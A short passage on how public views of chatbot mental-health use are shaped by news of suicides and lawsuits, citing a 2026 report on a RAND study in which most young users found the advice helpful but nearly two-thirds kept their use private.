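People may also judge other users mainly by news coverage, which often concerns suicides and lawsuits. Ordinary good experiences are less visible. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026) reports that most young users in the RAND study found the advice helpful, but nearly two-thirds had never told anyone they were using a chatbot for it.
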